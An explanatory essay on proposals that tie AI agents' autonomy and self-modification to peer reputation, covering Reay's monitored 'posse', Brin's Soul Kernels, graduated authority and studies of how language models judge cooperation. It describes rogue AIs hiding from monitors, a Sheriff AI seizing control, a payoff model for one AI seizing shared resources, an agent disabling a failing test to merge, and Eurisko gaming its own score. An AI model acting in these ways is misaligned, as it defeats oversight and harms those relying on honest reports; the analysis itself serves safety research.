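# Reputation as a condition for AI agents to act or modify themselves

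## The proposal and the argument behind it

A reputation gate is a rule that grants or refuses an agent a power based on its reputation. Several authors have proposed such gates for AI. Under these proposals, AI agents and humans would share a code of conduct, peers would record who follows it, and only AI agents with a good record could act without human approval or modify themselves.

Websites have also long used reputation to decide what people may do. Stack Internal's *What is reputation?*, a help page for a question-and-answer service, describes reputation as a rough measure of how much the community trusts a user. Anyone may ask, answer and edit, but other privileges require points, and users at the top level have many of the moderators' tools. On Stack Overflow, a related public site, a user needs 1,500 points to create a subject tag, and 3,000 points and certain badges to stand for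 election as a moderator, according to a list on Meta Stack Exchange.

### The terms, and one example

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, usually with tools such as a command line or a web browser. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) count both the language model and the "harness" around it as parts of the agent. The harness is the instructions, memory, tools and control code that turn the model's output into actions. Changing any part of the harness can change what the agent does, even if the model stays the same.

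Suppose a coding agent edits and tests a project's software. At first, a human reviews each of its changes before merging it into the project's shared code. After some months of good work, the agent requests permission to merge its changes without review. Later, it requests permission to rewrite its own instructions, including the rule for when to run the full set of tests.

The company that deploys this agent is its principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is responsible for it. Its peers are the other agents and humans who can observe it, rate it or refuse to deal with it, such as the project's maintainers and a second agent that looks for security holes. The code of conduct is the shared rules they use to judge it. One rule might forbid switching off a failing test to get a change accepted.

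Reputation is what others believe or have recorded about an agent's past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish this public history from trust, which they define as a private threshold set for each task by whoever assigns it. The coding agent might have an excellent public record and still not meet a hospital's threshold for working on patient software.

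Letting the agent merge without review would widen its autonomy, the range of actions it may take without prior human approval. Rewriting its instructions would be self-modification, which is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code, instructions, memory or tools. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for edits to the prompts and code an agent runs on but not its weights, though a gate on self-improvement would have to cover weights as well.

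Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, draw the line between the two requests sharply: repairing a program changes the program, while self-modification changes whatever will repair the next one. A faulty merge damages one project, and a maintainer can often undo it. A faulty instruction can affect every task that follows. Their survey of 108 research methods supplies an example for each part of an agent:

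- Memory: Reflexion writes down a verbal comment on a failed attempt and consults it on the next try.
- Tools: Live-SWE-agent writes small utilities for itself while it works on a software fault. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, rose from 70.6% to 75.4%.
- Code: the Darwin Gödel Machine picks an agent from an archive, has a model edit that agent's source code, and tests the variant on coding tasks. On part of the same benchmark its score went from 20% to 50%.
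- Weights: in Self-Play SWE-RL a model plants faults in isolated copies of software projects, tries to repair them, and trains on the results, for a gain of 10.4 percentage points.

The evaluation settings differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods. Commercial products are more conservative than the research. Of the 14 that Zhou and colleagues list as of September 2026, 11 keep only memories, skills or similar resources from one task to the next. The other three modify the harness. One of them, Prime Agent, can edit its own prompts and records each revision so that a user can undo it. None of the 14 publicly documents updates to its weights from a customer's code. Google's Gemini CLI drafts new memories and skills but holds them for review. A reputation gate would let a well-regarded agent skip this kind of review.

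### Licences, tests and permission lists

Institutions already have other ways to decide who may do what, such as licensing. An authority examines the applicant and vouches for it until the licence expires or the authority withdraws it. For the coding agent, that would mean an industry body certifying it to merge code without review. A reputation comes instead from those who have dealt with the agent, and it can change with each new dealing. The two can work side by side. For routine, low-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant a standing permission on the basis of either a current safety certification or a reputation score above a threshold.

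A technical test before release measures one version of a system under conditions the testers chose. Passing shows that the system behaved well on the test cases, but the coding agent may have stored a hundred new memories since then. Reputation builds up after release, through real work, and covers situations the testers didn't think of. However, a bad report usually comes after the harm, while a test can reveal a fault before anyone suffers from it.

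Another control is the fixed permission list, the most common control on software. For example, a list might let an agent read the project and run the tests, but not publish anything. According to Zhang and Zhang, such lists work poorly for agents that change. If the list is generous, later versions of the agent that the user never evaluated inherit its permissions without notice. A tight list eventually stops useful work or produces so many confirmation requests that users tire of them. Even if the agent stays the same, the list can become outdated when the task moves from editing and testing to publishing.

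Their analysis also separates competence (what an agent can work out) from authority (what the surrounding system permits it to do), and greater competence does not by itself justify greater authority. They would let evidence of good performance widen an agent's authority only up to an effect ceiling, a limit that the user sets when granting permission and that later performance cannot raise. A pure reputation gate has no such limit, so an agent with a good enough record can gain every power on the scale.

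### Why the idea appeals

A reputation system doesn't need a central inspector who understands every agent. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of agents' skills and past activity would scale to a large market. A central coordinator is also a single point of failure, and it becomes a bottleneck when it has too many agents to oversee. Peers already see how an agent behaves in the course of ordinary work. The maintainers who read the coding agent's changes can notice that they keep breaking things without knowing anything about the agent's weights.

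Trust can also grow with experience. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call "graduated authority", an agent with little trust works under mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a high reputation works with little intervention. The decision about whether to let the coding agent merge code without review can therefore wait until it has a record. Supervision takes less effort as that record lengthens, and the agent has a reason to behave well because a damaged reputation cuts its future earnings.

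Some of the infrastructure already exists in ERC-8004, which *AgentValve* (2026) describes as a proposed standard whose contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. It provides one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback about them, and one through which an agent can request independent verification of its work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) want reputation to become a main control on coding agents. It would help determine the checks before a merge and how much data and how many tools an agent can access.

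### The argument in seven premises

The proposals rarely set out their reasoning as a single argument. Put in that form, the conclusion is that a community will keep serious misconduct rare if it lets only agents with a good reputation act autonomously or modify themselves. It rests on these premises:

1. Peers can recognise breaches of the code, and will sanction them.
2. Peer reports yield an accurate score.
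3. Losing its reputation costs an agent more than a breach gains it.
4. The record stays attached to the same agent.
5. A good record predicts good conduct with greater powers.
6. Others can stop an agent that has no reputation.
7. Someone has the authority to set the code and settle disputes.

Suppose the coding agent disables a failing test and merges the change. If the maintainers can't distinguish this from legitimate cleanup, or notice it but don't report it, the agent's record stays clean. Even if they do report it, a scoring method that gives their complaint no more weight than praise from a crowd of fake identities will let the agent pass a reputation check it should fail.

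An accurate score does not deter an agent that can gain more by misbehaving than it would lose with its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the choice as one between the continuing value of a good reputation and the immediate gain from exploiting it. *Defect or Cooperate*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a banker who earns a steady 10% a year by following his firm's rules on risk. If he breaks them, he earns 20% until the firm finds out, dismisses him and takes back his bonuses. His choice depends on how likely he thinks he is to get caught before he retires. The third premise therefore depends on the first, because even a heavy penalty deters little if peers seldom impose it. The third premise must also hold once the agent has the power that the gate grants. An agent that can merge code into widely used software without review could gain far more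 from one hidden back door than it could while a human read every line.

The penalty must also stay with the offender. *Tempting the Agent* observes that if an agent can easily drop its identity and return under a new one, the loss of reputation need not be permanent and may not discipline it. Self-modification adds a difficulty that human reputation systems seldom face. Once the coding agent has rewritten its instructions, its record describes the conduct of an agent with different instructions. Unless someone can explain why that record still applies, the agent's first use of its power to modify itself removes the grounds for granting that power.

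The fifth premise is easy to overlook because it sounds like the definition of a good reputation. But the coding agent earned its record while humans reviewed its work, so the record contains no unreviewed merges. Skill at repairing programs also differs from skill at revising the rules for repairing them. A defender of the proposal might answer that an agent with enough to lose will behave well with any power, but deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes, and the stakes for both sides rise with the agent's power. Where deterrence fails, the record can't reliably predict good behavior either, because an agent waiting for a bigger prize builds the same spotless record as an honest one.

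All of this applies only to agents that need the system's permission to act. An agent with stolen credentials, or one running on rented computers outside the system, can act without it. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that immediately cancel an agent's access rights, along with any it has passed to other agents, when its score drops suddenly, but these work only where somebody controls the access.

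*Defect or Cooperate* calculates how reliably a group would have to defeat a defector that is strong enough to resist. Ten AIs of equal strength share a pool of resources, and one of them considers seizing all of it. Let F be its chance of success, and G the chance that, if it cooperates, none of the others succeeds in a seizure and it keeps its tenth. Seizing is worth F and cooperating is worth G/10, so cooperating is better only if G is more than ten times F. If the group defeats a defector 99% of the time, F is 0.01 and G is about 0.99, so cooperating is worth almost ten times as much as seizing. At 90%, F is 0.1 and G is about 0.9, so seizing is worth slightly more. The model is crude, since it assumes that each AI cares only about its expected share, but it shows how demanding the sixth premise becomes when a breach could win everything.

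Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a breach. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, derives reputation from monitoring, verification and adjudication before using it to admit or exclude an agent. The maintainers may hold that switching off the test broke the code, while the principal replies that the agent did as it was told. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this kind of case, warning that an agent that faithfully carries out a malicious instruction may take blame that belongs to the human who gave it. If no one settles the dispute, the agent has two incompatible records, and each gatekeeper can pick the one it prefers.

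The argument needs all seven of its premises to hold. Even if each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all seven hold would be only about 48%. The premises are not independent, so a single change can weaken or strengthen several of them. If agents could easily get new identities, that would corrupt the score, soften the penalty and detach the record from the agent, while a reliable way to tie each agent to its principal would help with all three. The premises can also hold partially, and how well they hold depends on the setting. Inside one company's code repository, an administrator can revoke the coding agent's access and rule on a disputed merge within hours. On an open network of agents with different owners, someone would first have to create the means to do either.

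## Proposals that tie an AI agent's powers to its reputation

Most proposals that tie an AI agent's powers to its reputation apply to the actions it may take. An agent with a good record may take on riskier work, or deal with partners who would otherwise refuse it. Fewer proposals make self-improvement depend on reputation. The most detailed of these comes from a series of eight essays that Douglas Reay published on LessWrong in 2018. One of the essays, *Defect or Cooperate*, describes ten AIs that share a pool of resources.

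### Gates on self-improvement

In *Environments for killing AIs* (2018), Reay imagines several AIs on the internet that can all rewrite themselves but have agreed not to improve as fast as they could. If one breaks the agreement, the others form a posse to "kill" it, a word Reay uses loosely. The posse might cut off the offender's computing power, or delete its code and every backup. It might also break into the offender and alter its code, or merely show that it could and wait for the offender to surrender.

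The posse first has to notice the breach, which Reay considers even harder than killing the AI. An AI can obscure its code or spread itself over many computers, and a less capable observer might not understand the code in time even with full access to it. Reay therefore has the posse treat every AI as rogue unless it provably keeps itself in a state that others can fully monitor. The AI may change its own code only in ways its monitor can assess, and no faster than the monitor can assess them. If the monitor falls behind on reading the AI's messages, the AI has to send fewer.

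In *Trustworthy Computing* (2018), Reay divides the work among four kinds of program:

- The Gateway controls a pool of computers called GlassNet, because everything on it is transparent. It grants programs access for a limited time, under rules that the posse and humanity have agreed.
- A Monitor reads the code and internal data of one AI and checks them against the standards which that AI and the posse have agreed.
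- The Watcher looks for AIs running on FogNet, Reay's name for all the computers outside the Gateway's control.
- A Sheriff investigates when the Watcher finds an unknown AI or a Monitor reports a breach. It proposes a solution, waits for the posse to confirm it, and carries it out with extra computing power from the Gateway.

A new AI joins the posse as follows:

1. The posse prepares a Monitor for the newcomer, with a fixed budget of computing power and a life of a set number of days. Everyone can read the Monitor's code, including the newcomer.
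2. Once all agree that the Monitor will do its job, the newcomer and the existing members each send the Gateway a signed message. The message approves one exact program, which it identifies by a digital fingerprint of the code.
3. The Gateway starts the Monitor, which creates its own cryptographic keys and tells the newcomer that it is ready.
4. The newcomer writes a transparent version of itself that meets the posse's standards, and gives the Monitor a token with which to read it.
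5. The Monitor confirms that the new version complies, and the Gateway starts it on GlassNet. The new version can then tell the old one that the transfer worked.
6. Just before the Monitor's time runs out, a more capable Monitor takes over, again with a limited life.

Each handover extends the member's record. After a year, the member can show that it complied when it joined and has since made no change that its Monitor couldn't understand. Other AIs use this record to decide how to treat the member, so it counts as a reputation, though an unusual one. It comes from a program that reads the AI's code, whereas most reputations come from those who have seen only the results of an agent's work. It also has only two values, compliant and non-compliant. A member that has complied for ten years gets the same scrutiny as one that joined last week, and the procedure doesn't let members with long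 records improve themselves faster.

Peers' opinions matter more at the end of the process. Reay sees the posse as a way to gain time until humanity settles on one AI that may become far more powerful than the rest. *Defect or Cooperate* mentions humans asking all the AIs to vote on which of them should be allowed to "boost ahead". In *Trustworthy Computing*, humans ask the AIs which candidates are the best prospects, and the Gateway shifts computing power accordingly. *Believable Promises* (2018) adds a version where humans write the final AI themselves and the existing AIs rate the competence and honesty of each other's advice. Humans could also leave the choice entirely to the AIs, or end the experiment and switch GlassNet off.

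A vote of this kind is fully a reputation gate, and the power it grants is close to unlimited. Reay's example of a bad candidate is Clippy, an AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Clippy is confident that it can convince humans it is friendly, but it worries that the other AIs will demand its source code and find out what it values. Inspecting the code keeps Clippy from winning. A vote based on conduct alone might well elect it, because its conduct could be perfect until then. The other AIs might also offer to let Clippy survive if it accepts a change to its values that forbids harm to humanity, which would make self-modification a condition of membership.

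The posse works only while its members stay close in ability. Reay imagines about 20 of them, with a small gap between the strongest and the weakest. If one member discovered how to use computing power a thousand times more efficiently, the others might fail to stop it even if they lent 90% of their resources, unless the Gateway controlled everything that member needed to run. This is one reason for tying the pace of improvement to the Monitor's understanding, since a sudden leap would endanger the posse even if the AI that made it had honest intentions.

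The Watcher is a full AI, and the posse controls it through a Monitor, as it does any member. To keep the Watcher strong enough without letting it improve itself, members donate old versions of their own code, perhaps months out of date, and test the mixture before using it. The Sheriff is harder to control. It has to improve even faster than a rogue that is improving at full speed, and its code may soon be too complex for any Monitor to check, which would leave the most powerful program as the only one without supervision. Reay admits that such a Sheriff might persuade humanity to hand over all of GlassNet, then kill every other AI. He still thinks the risk acceptable because the Sheriff's job is short and has a definite end. It doesn't need to know what humanity will want in a thousand years, only what the posse would think of, say, blowing up the Earth to be sure of killing one rogue.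 That is a fair answer to the worry that a Sheriff will misread its orders, but it gives much less reason to expect a Sheriff that is stronger than everyone else to shut itself down afterwards.

Newcomers also need grounds to trust the posse, since GlassNet could be a trap for young AIs. *Believable Promises* suggests filming people at several sites as they start the system from published code, and letting anyone inspect machines at random later. An AI would also fear that rivals who knew its code could simulate it and predict its moves in a negotiation. Reay therefore wants each Monitor to run across many machines whose locations are hard to trace, so that no other AI can spy on what it reads. This means members can't judge each other directly and have to rely on what the Monitor reports.

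The posse may prefer to win a rogue's cooperation by promising it resources for its own goals, which creates an incentive to produce rogues. In response, Reay proposes that several rogues with nearly identical goals should not each collect a full reward, or that the reward should depend on the computers and algorithms a newcomer brings.

### Rivals that denounce each other

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the novelist David Brin argues that only one method has ever restrained powerful people, which is to have them compete and hold each other accountable. Lawyers expose other lawyers' tricks, for example, and companies expose their competitors'. Brin expects that soon only AIs will be fast enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he wants them to compete and hold each other accountable too.

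This requires AIs that are separate individuals. Brin thinks most people picture AI as the tool of a few large institutions, as a mass of copies that spreads everywhere, or as one all-powerful machine. None of these arrangements has distinct rivals to accuse or punish. He wants incentives for AIs to form separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name. Because an AI could forge a name that is only a code, each one above a certain level of ability would also keep a "Soul Kernel" in one particular piece of computer memory, though most of its work could still happen elsewhere. Any customer or rival could query the kernel, like checking a driver's licence, to confirm which AI they were dealing with. Brin considered recording identities on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter), but its security rests on present human theories, which AIs might surpass.

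Brin proposes that AIs earn memory, processing power or physical resources for exposing misconduct by others, without anyone having to list the forbidden behaviours in advance. He expects clever AIs to find loopholes in any fixed code, as powerful humans always have, and wants the definition of bad behaviour to change over time, with continuing input from humans. Customers, institutions and well-behaved AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that failed to verify its identity. An AI could also lose its kernel through a court case, or because the owner of its host computer disowned it. It would then become an outlaw unless it found another trusted host or offered a revised version of itself that seemed better. Weaker AIs would need a stronger AI with its own kernel to vouch for them.

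Brin's plan centres on an identity check, and he says much less about the record attached to the identity. A query to the kernel confirms who an AI is, but not how it has behaved. In WIRED, Brin says accused AIs would get some form of due process, which he expressly declines to design. That is a large gap, because an AI that earns processing power from a successful denunciation has a motive to make false ones. Brin is also generous to disgraced AIs, which could regain trust by changing themselves, provided the new version looks convincing. Under Reay's rules, by contrast, an AI loses its standing if it changes itself in a way its Monitor can't follow.

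Brin came closer to putting a condition on growth in a blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023). He proposes that AIs which become larger or smarter and also act benevolently should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into AIs small enough to keep the competition fair. Any AI could still improve itself, and only reproduction would depend on good conduct. Splitting would also make a successful AI smaller before it could dominate the others. It is doubtful that an AI would regard this as a reward. Brin calls this part tricky and expects some AI to cheat, perhaps by flooding the world with offspring. He also agreed with a reader who wrote that competitive games need rules and referees. He therefore accepts more regulation on his blog than in his essay, although rules for a fair contest are compatible with an open-ended list of offences.

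The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the case. A reader who commented on *Defect or Cooperate* agreed that people mostly keep each other in check, but suspected that they are restrained more by being mortal, fragile and largely unable to improve themselves. AIs might share none of these limits. If the reader is right, the rough equality that Brin takes from human institutions would need another source. His only specific suggestion for maintaining it is to split up the most successful AIs.

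### Shared morals and divided power without a gate

Two other lines of work also seek a common order for humans and AIs but do not make power depend on reputation. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser (2014) wants one morality for all intelligent beings, whatever they are made of. He takes its content from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that the function of morality is to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. The full title of a later paper, *Designing, Implementing and Enforcing a Coherent System of Laws, Ethics and Morals* (Waser, 2015), includes humans among the "intelligent machines" that the system is for.

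In the 2014 paper, Waser puts enforcement inside the agent. People can't simply switch off guilt or shame, and he credits such emotions with saving them from greed and addiction. He would give an AI similar moral emotions, which it could not modify and which could overrule its calculations. One of them would keep it from ever wanting to be without equals. He also proposes scoring actions by how they affect other individuals' ability to pursue goals that nearly everyone has, such as survival, self-improvement and community, but the score grants no privileges.

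In 2008, Waser argued that any intelligence with enough foresight would see that ignoring others works only until they band together against it. Fox and Shulman objected in 2010 that an AI might be too powerful for others to threaten. Waser still believes that living among diverse equals will eventually make cooperation the stronger drive, but he accepts that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to cause serious trouble. The paper proposes built-in emotions, rather than peer enforcement, as the safeguard during that period.

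He supports the ban on modifying them with an early case of a program gaming its own evaluation. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented rules of thumb and gave each a "Worth" score. One of the first soon had nearly the highest score possible, 999. Lenat's team found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules had access to all its code and could have reached any ordinary safeguard, so the team finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not change. The Worth score worked much like a reputation, and Eurisko corrupted it without any plan to deceive. A gate on self-modification therefore needs a record that the agent can't edit, whether or not artificial guilt is a good idea.

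Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, propose dividing power among many AGIs instead of trying to give a single one the right goals. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that exceeds humans at all intellectual tasks. Many parties would deploy AGIs at the same time for different ends, and none would be able to dominate. They regard companies and states as superintelligences that humans already live with, and take the US Constitution as a model because its designers concentrated on preventing tyranny rather than creating an ideal government.

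Reputation has a modest place in this scheme. Peterson and colleagues describe six techniques that a principal can use to get an agent to do what the principal wants. For a coding agent, they would look roughly like this:

- choose carefully which agent to admit;
- inspect its internal workings;
- allow it only the access that the task needs;
- explain the request clearly;
- reward cooperation;
- monitor the effects of its work and feed them into its reputation.

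The techniques are meant to cover for each other's weaknesses. Access limits, for example, do little to stop an agent that profits from misusing access it legitimately has, but rewards can make that misuse less attractive. A good reputation is one of six safeguards, and it doesn't entitle the agent to have the other five relaxed.

The same authors offer an answer to Reay's worry about who watches the watchers. To guard against weapons built with advanced nanotechnology, they suggest a network of automatic monitors that also monitor each other and take physical action against any that malfunction. Humans would see the network's data only when some activity met criteria agreed in advance. Because the network would effectively hold a monopoly of force, they want its design to be open and all sides to release it at the same time. They see no simple way to stop one side from building it early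 and striking first.

Peterson and colleagues also put less weight on keeping AIs equal in strength, because a formally secure computer system protects against attackers regardless of how intelligent they are. Their best example is seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security, which also withstood a simulated attack by a team of experts. However, the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers describe. They also think a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure one is very unlikely to be widely adopted.

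Humans take part in this order mainly as owners. Once AGIs outperform people at everything, human skills will have little market value, so people will need capital to have something to trade. The paper suggests a one-time division of the unclaimed resources of space into equal shares for everyone alive on a chosen day, with most of each share held in trust at first.

### Gates on tasks and access

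The 2026 designs are for software agents that do paid work. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which oversight and transaction caps loosen as trust in an agent grows. How much trust an agent needs depends on the task. An irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a database, calls for stricter controls than a reversible one, such as drafting the email. A task that involves little private information can go to a less trusted agent.

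The ease of checking the result also matters. Software can verify a mathematical proof automatically, so whoever assigns the work hardly needs to trust the agent that produced it. Open-ended research is difficult to check, so it requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive human supervision. A reputation gate is therefore most useful for tasks whose results are hard to verify, but past ratings are least reliable on those tasks because the raters couldn't easily verify the results either.

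Tomašev and colleagues want trust to match an agent's real abilities, and describe how it can be too high or too low. Current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so an agent's own account of its abilities is a poor guide. People may also quickly stop trusting an automated system after one unexpected error. A reputation score that closely follows such reactions would fall more after a rare but visible mistake than after frequent hidden ones.

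When agents pass a task down a long chain of delegation, each may carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger its safety filters, and a small misunderstanding at the start can become a large one by the end. The paper proposes that agents challenge a request, or ask a human to confirm it, when it is technically permitted but ambiguous in context. A reputation system could easily discourage this. If those who assign work give better ratings to agents that comply without questions, more careful agents will end up with lower scores and tighter limits.

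In this framework, humans assign work to agents, supervise it, and decide what counts as good when a task is a matter of taste, such as designing a logo. AI agents may also assign work to humans, who would then be judged as workers in the same market. Software already allocates tasks and sets performance targets in ride-hailing and logistics, and Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to stress and worse jobs. They also leave open how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many errors. Requiring less supervision of trusted agents would reduce experts' workload, which gives companies a reason to set a low threshold for trust.

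AgentCity's rule for admitting agents and AgentReputation's limits on data and tools also tie an agent's powers to its reputation. For coding agents, acting and self-modification can overlap. If an agent's instructions are in an ordinary text file, an agent with permission to write to that file has permission to modify itself. A reputation requirement designed only for actions may therefore also allow self-modification, unless the designer lists the agent's instructions, memory and tools as separately protected. Such changes are also harder to reverse than they seem, because restoring the old instructions, which takes seconds, does not undo whatever the agent did while following the new ones.

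The table compares the main proposals. Only the first makes the pace of self-improvement depend on an AI's standing with the others.

| Proposal | Who judges | Rules | Power at stake | Sanction | Part humans play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reay, *Trustworthy Computing* | A Monitor reads each AI's code, and the posse confirms any action against it | Standards agreed between the posse and the AI | Running on GlassNet and improving oneself | Loss of computing power, forced changes to code, or deletion | Help set the Gateway's rules, and choose the final AI or shut GlassNet down |
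| Brin | Rival AIs, customers and courts | A verified identity, with no fixed list of offences | Doing business, and reproducing | Refusal to deal, loss of the kernel, outlaw status | Customers, owners of host computers, and a say in what counts as bad conduct |
| Waser | The agent's own moral emotions | One morality for humans and machines | None | Internal emotions comparable to guilt and shame | Design the emotions and live by the same morality |
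| Peterson and colleagues | Principals, and watchers that check each other | Voluntary dealings under agreed rules | None that depends on reputation | Loss of rewards or reputation, and physical action against faulty watchers | Owners of capital and trading partners |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Whoever assigns the task, using the agent's public record | The terms and limits of each task | Larger transactions with less oversight | Tighter limits, or immediate loss of access | Assign, supervise and sometimes carry out the work |

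## Codes of conduct and whether peers enforce them

A code of conduct that peers enforce needs two kinds of rule. Conduct rules, such as the ban on switching off a failing test, cover what an agent may do. Judging rules cover how peers should rate one another for the way they treat an offender. Suppose the coding agent switches off a failing test, and a second agent refuses to review its changes. The refusal delays the project and looks uncooperative to anyone who hasn't heard of the offence. If peers rate the second agent lower for refusing, its reputation suffers because it enforced the code, and the next reviewer has a reason to keep quiet and approve the change.

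Biologists and game theorists study this problem as part of indirect reciprocity, in which cooperation lasts because third parties reward or shun an agent for how it treated others. For example, Ann helps Bob without expecting anything back from him, because she expects Carol to hear of it and help her later.

### The donation game

The standard model of indirect reciprocity is the donation game, in which two players meet as donor and recipient. The donor can help, giving up 1 point so that the recipient gains 3, or it can refuse, which leaves both scores unchanged. The players then swap roles and move on to new partners. Over two rounds, each player gains 2 points if everyone helps and none if nobody does. A player that accepts help but refuses to help others gains 3. Refusing is therefore always better for a player, unless it changes how others treat that player later.

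*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when a reputation is valuable enough to change the donor's choice. Let γ be the weight a player puts on the next round's points compared with this round's, or the chance that there will be a next round. A donor that helps and keeps its good name loses 1 point now, gains 3γ as a recipient in the next round, loses γ² in the round after, and so on, for a total of (3γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). A donor that refuses gets nothing now and, if everybody shuns it afterwards, nothing later. Helping is then at least as good as refusing if γ is at least 1/3, which is the 1 point a donor loses divided by the 3 points a recipient gains. If γ is 0.9, helping is worth almost 9 points.

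That condition is easy to meet, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. If the players know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in it. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Even in an endless game, universal refusal to help is also stable, because a player gains nothing from a good reputation if nobody else rewards it.

### Four norms for judging others

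Researchers call the judging rules in these models norms. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, describe a norm with four numbers. Each is the probability that an observer gives the donor a good rating after it has, in this order, helped a good recipient, refused a good recipient, helped a bad recipient, or refused a bad recipient. Four norms are especially common in the theory:

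| Norm | Four probabilities | Rating for helping a known cheat | Rating for refusing a known cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | (1, 0, 1, 1) | Good | Good |
| Shunning | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Bad | Good |

The norms agree on how to treat honest recipients and differ only over cheats. An agent that refuses to review a cheat's changes loses its good rating under image scoring, which counts only whether it helped. Under shunning, it gets a bad rating whether it refuses or agrees. Simple standing permits the refusal but doesn't require it, while stern judging does require it.

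These differences matter when people make mistakes. Suppose everyone in a large group helps only those in good standing, but donors who mean to help fail to do so 1% of the time, and observers misrecord 1% of their verdicts. With public ratings, the equations that Pires and colleagues use imply that about 98% of the group is in good standing at any time under simple standing or stern judging, but only about 34% under image scoring or shunning. Under these last two rules, an accidental refusal gives one player a bad name, the next donor rightly refuses that player and gets a bad name for it, and bad names spread to people who have always followed the code.

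Image scoring has one advantage over shunning, because a player that helps everybody keeps its good reputation. But such players also help cheats, which probably explains why simple standing does worse than stern judging once players can change their strategies. Under simple standing, a player that helps a cheat loses a point but keeps its reputation, so indiscriminate helpers can become common enough to sustain cheats.

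### How language models judge

If AI agents are to enforce a code, the norm they apply in practice is the one that matters. Pires and colleagues asked 21 language models to rate donors as "good" or "bad" in 43,200 short scenarios. Each scenario included the model's own earlier opinion of the recipient, also good or bad, and whether the donor helped. The scenarios varied in wording, the reason the recipient needed help, and the two people's names, which came from four parts of the world.

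When the recipient was honest, nearly all the models' ratings matched the theory, with good ratings for donors who helped and bad ratings for those who refused. The main exception was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, which gave a good rating to 85% of the donors who refused to help a good person.

Phi-3.5 Mini approved of 3% of refusals to help a bad recipient, Claude 3.5 Haiku 14%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62%, GPT-4o 69% and Llama 3.3 70B 83%. Most models also approved of helping a bad recipient, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, larger and newer versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came near stern judging, giving a good rating to just 27% of the donors who helped a bad recipient.

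These gaps are large enough to disrupt a community whose members run on different models. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B both watch an agent refuse to deal with a known cheat. If their verdicts varied independently from case to case, they would disagree about 74% of the time, and the agent would then gain reputation with one and lose it with the other for the same act. All 21 models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their individual percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the study gives little reason to expect developers to converge on a norm by accident. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the same company released within months of each other, differed by almost 50 percentage points.

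The models were also sensitive to details that a fair judge would ignore. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names moved the average verdict by up to almost 10 percentage points. Context had a larger effect: models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the scenario named a specific need and spelled out the cost and benefit of helping than when it was vague. Some of this may be reasonable, since withholding food money is harsher than declining an unspecified favour, but it still means that an agent can't be sure how its peers will judge a refusal.

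Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, typically because they had too little information or because the answer depended on one's values. They declined more often when the donor had refused to help. The averages exclude these answers. Declining to judge a stranger on two sentences of evidence is sensible, but a peer that abstains whenever somebody behaves badly does little to enforce a code of conduct.

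### What the verdicts do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then simulated how people would behave if they relied on such verdicts. In the simulation, 100 people play the donation game, with a benefit five times the cost. Each always helps, never helps, or helps only those in good standing, and tends to copy others who earn more. Everyone adopts the same language model's verdict on each donor. When all reputations are public, donors help in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. With most of the 21 models, the rate is between 50% and 75%.

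GPT-4o did worse than its treatment of cheats would suggest. Its ratings were close to simple standing, but it also gave a good rating to 20% of the donors who refused to help an honest recipient, and cooperation suffered. A community can treat its enforcers well and still fail because it is too lenient about ordinary offences.

The ranking changes when reputations are private, with each person keeping a separate opinion of everyone else. Cooperation under the Llama 3.3 70B norm, the best performer with public reputations, falls almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, does about as well as before. The results differ because stern judging depends on what the observer thinks of the recipient. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she knows he cheats. Carol, who thinks Bob is honest, now considers Ann a cheat, while Dan, who knows about Bob, approves of her. Carol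 and Dan now disagree about Ann as well as Bob, and will disagree about whoever deals with her next. Under image scoring, Bob's reputation doesn't affect how they judge Ann, so their disagreement about him doesn't spread to other people.

Gossip can repair some of the damage. In each act of gossip in the simulation, one randomly chosen person copies another's opinion. After 100 acts, one per person on average, disagreement falls to about 37% of its original level, and after 300 it falls to about 5%. A strict norm therefore needs a shared record or a lot of gossip. Stern judging could work inside one company's code repository, where every agent reads the same log, but it could set honest agents against each other on an open network where agents from different owners see different parts of each other's conduct.

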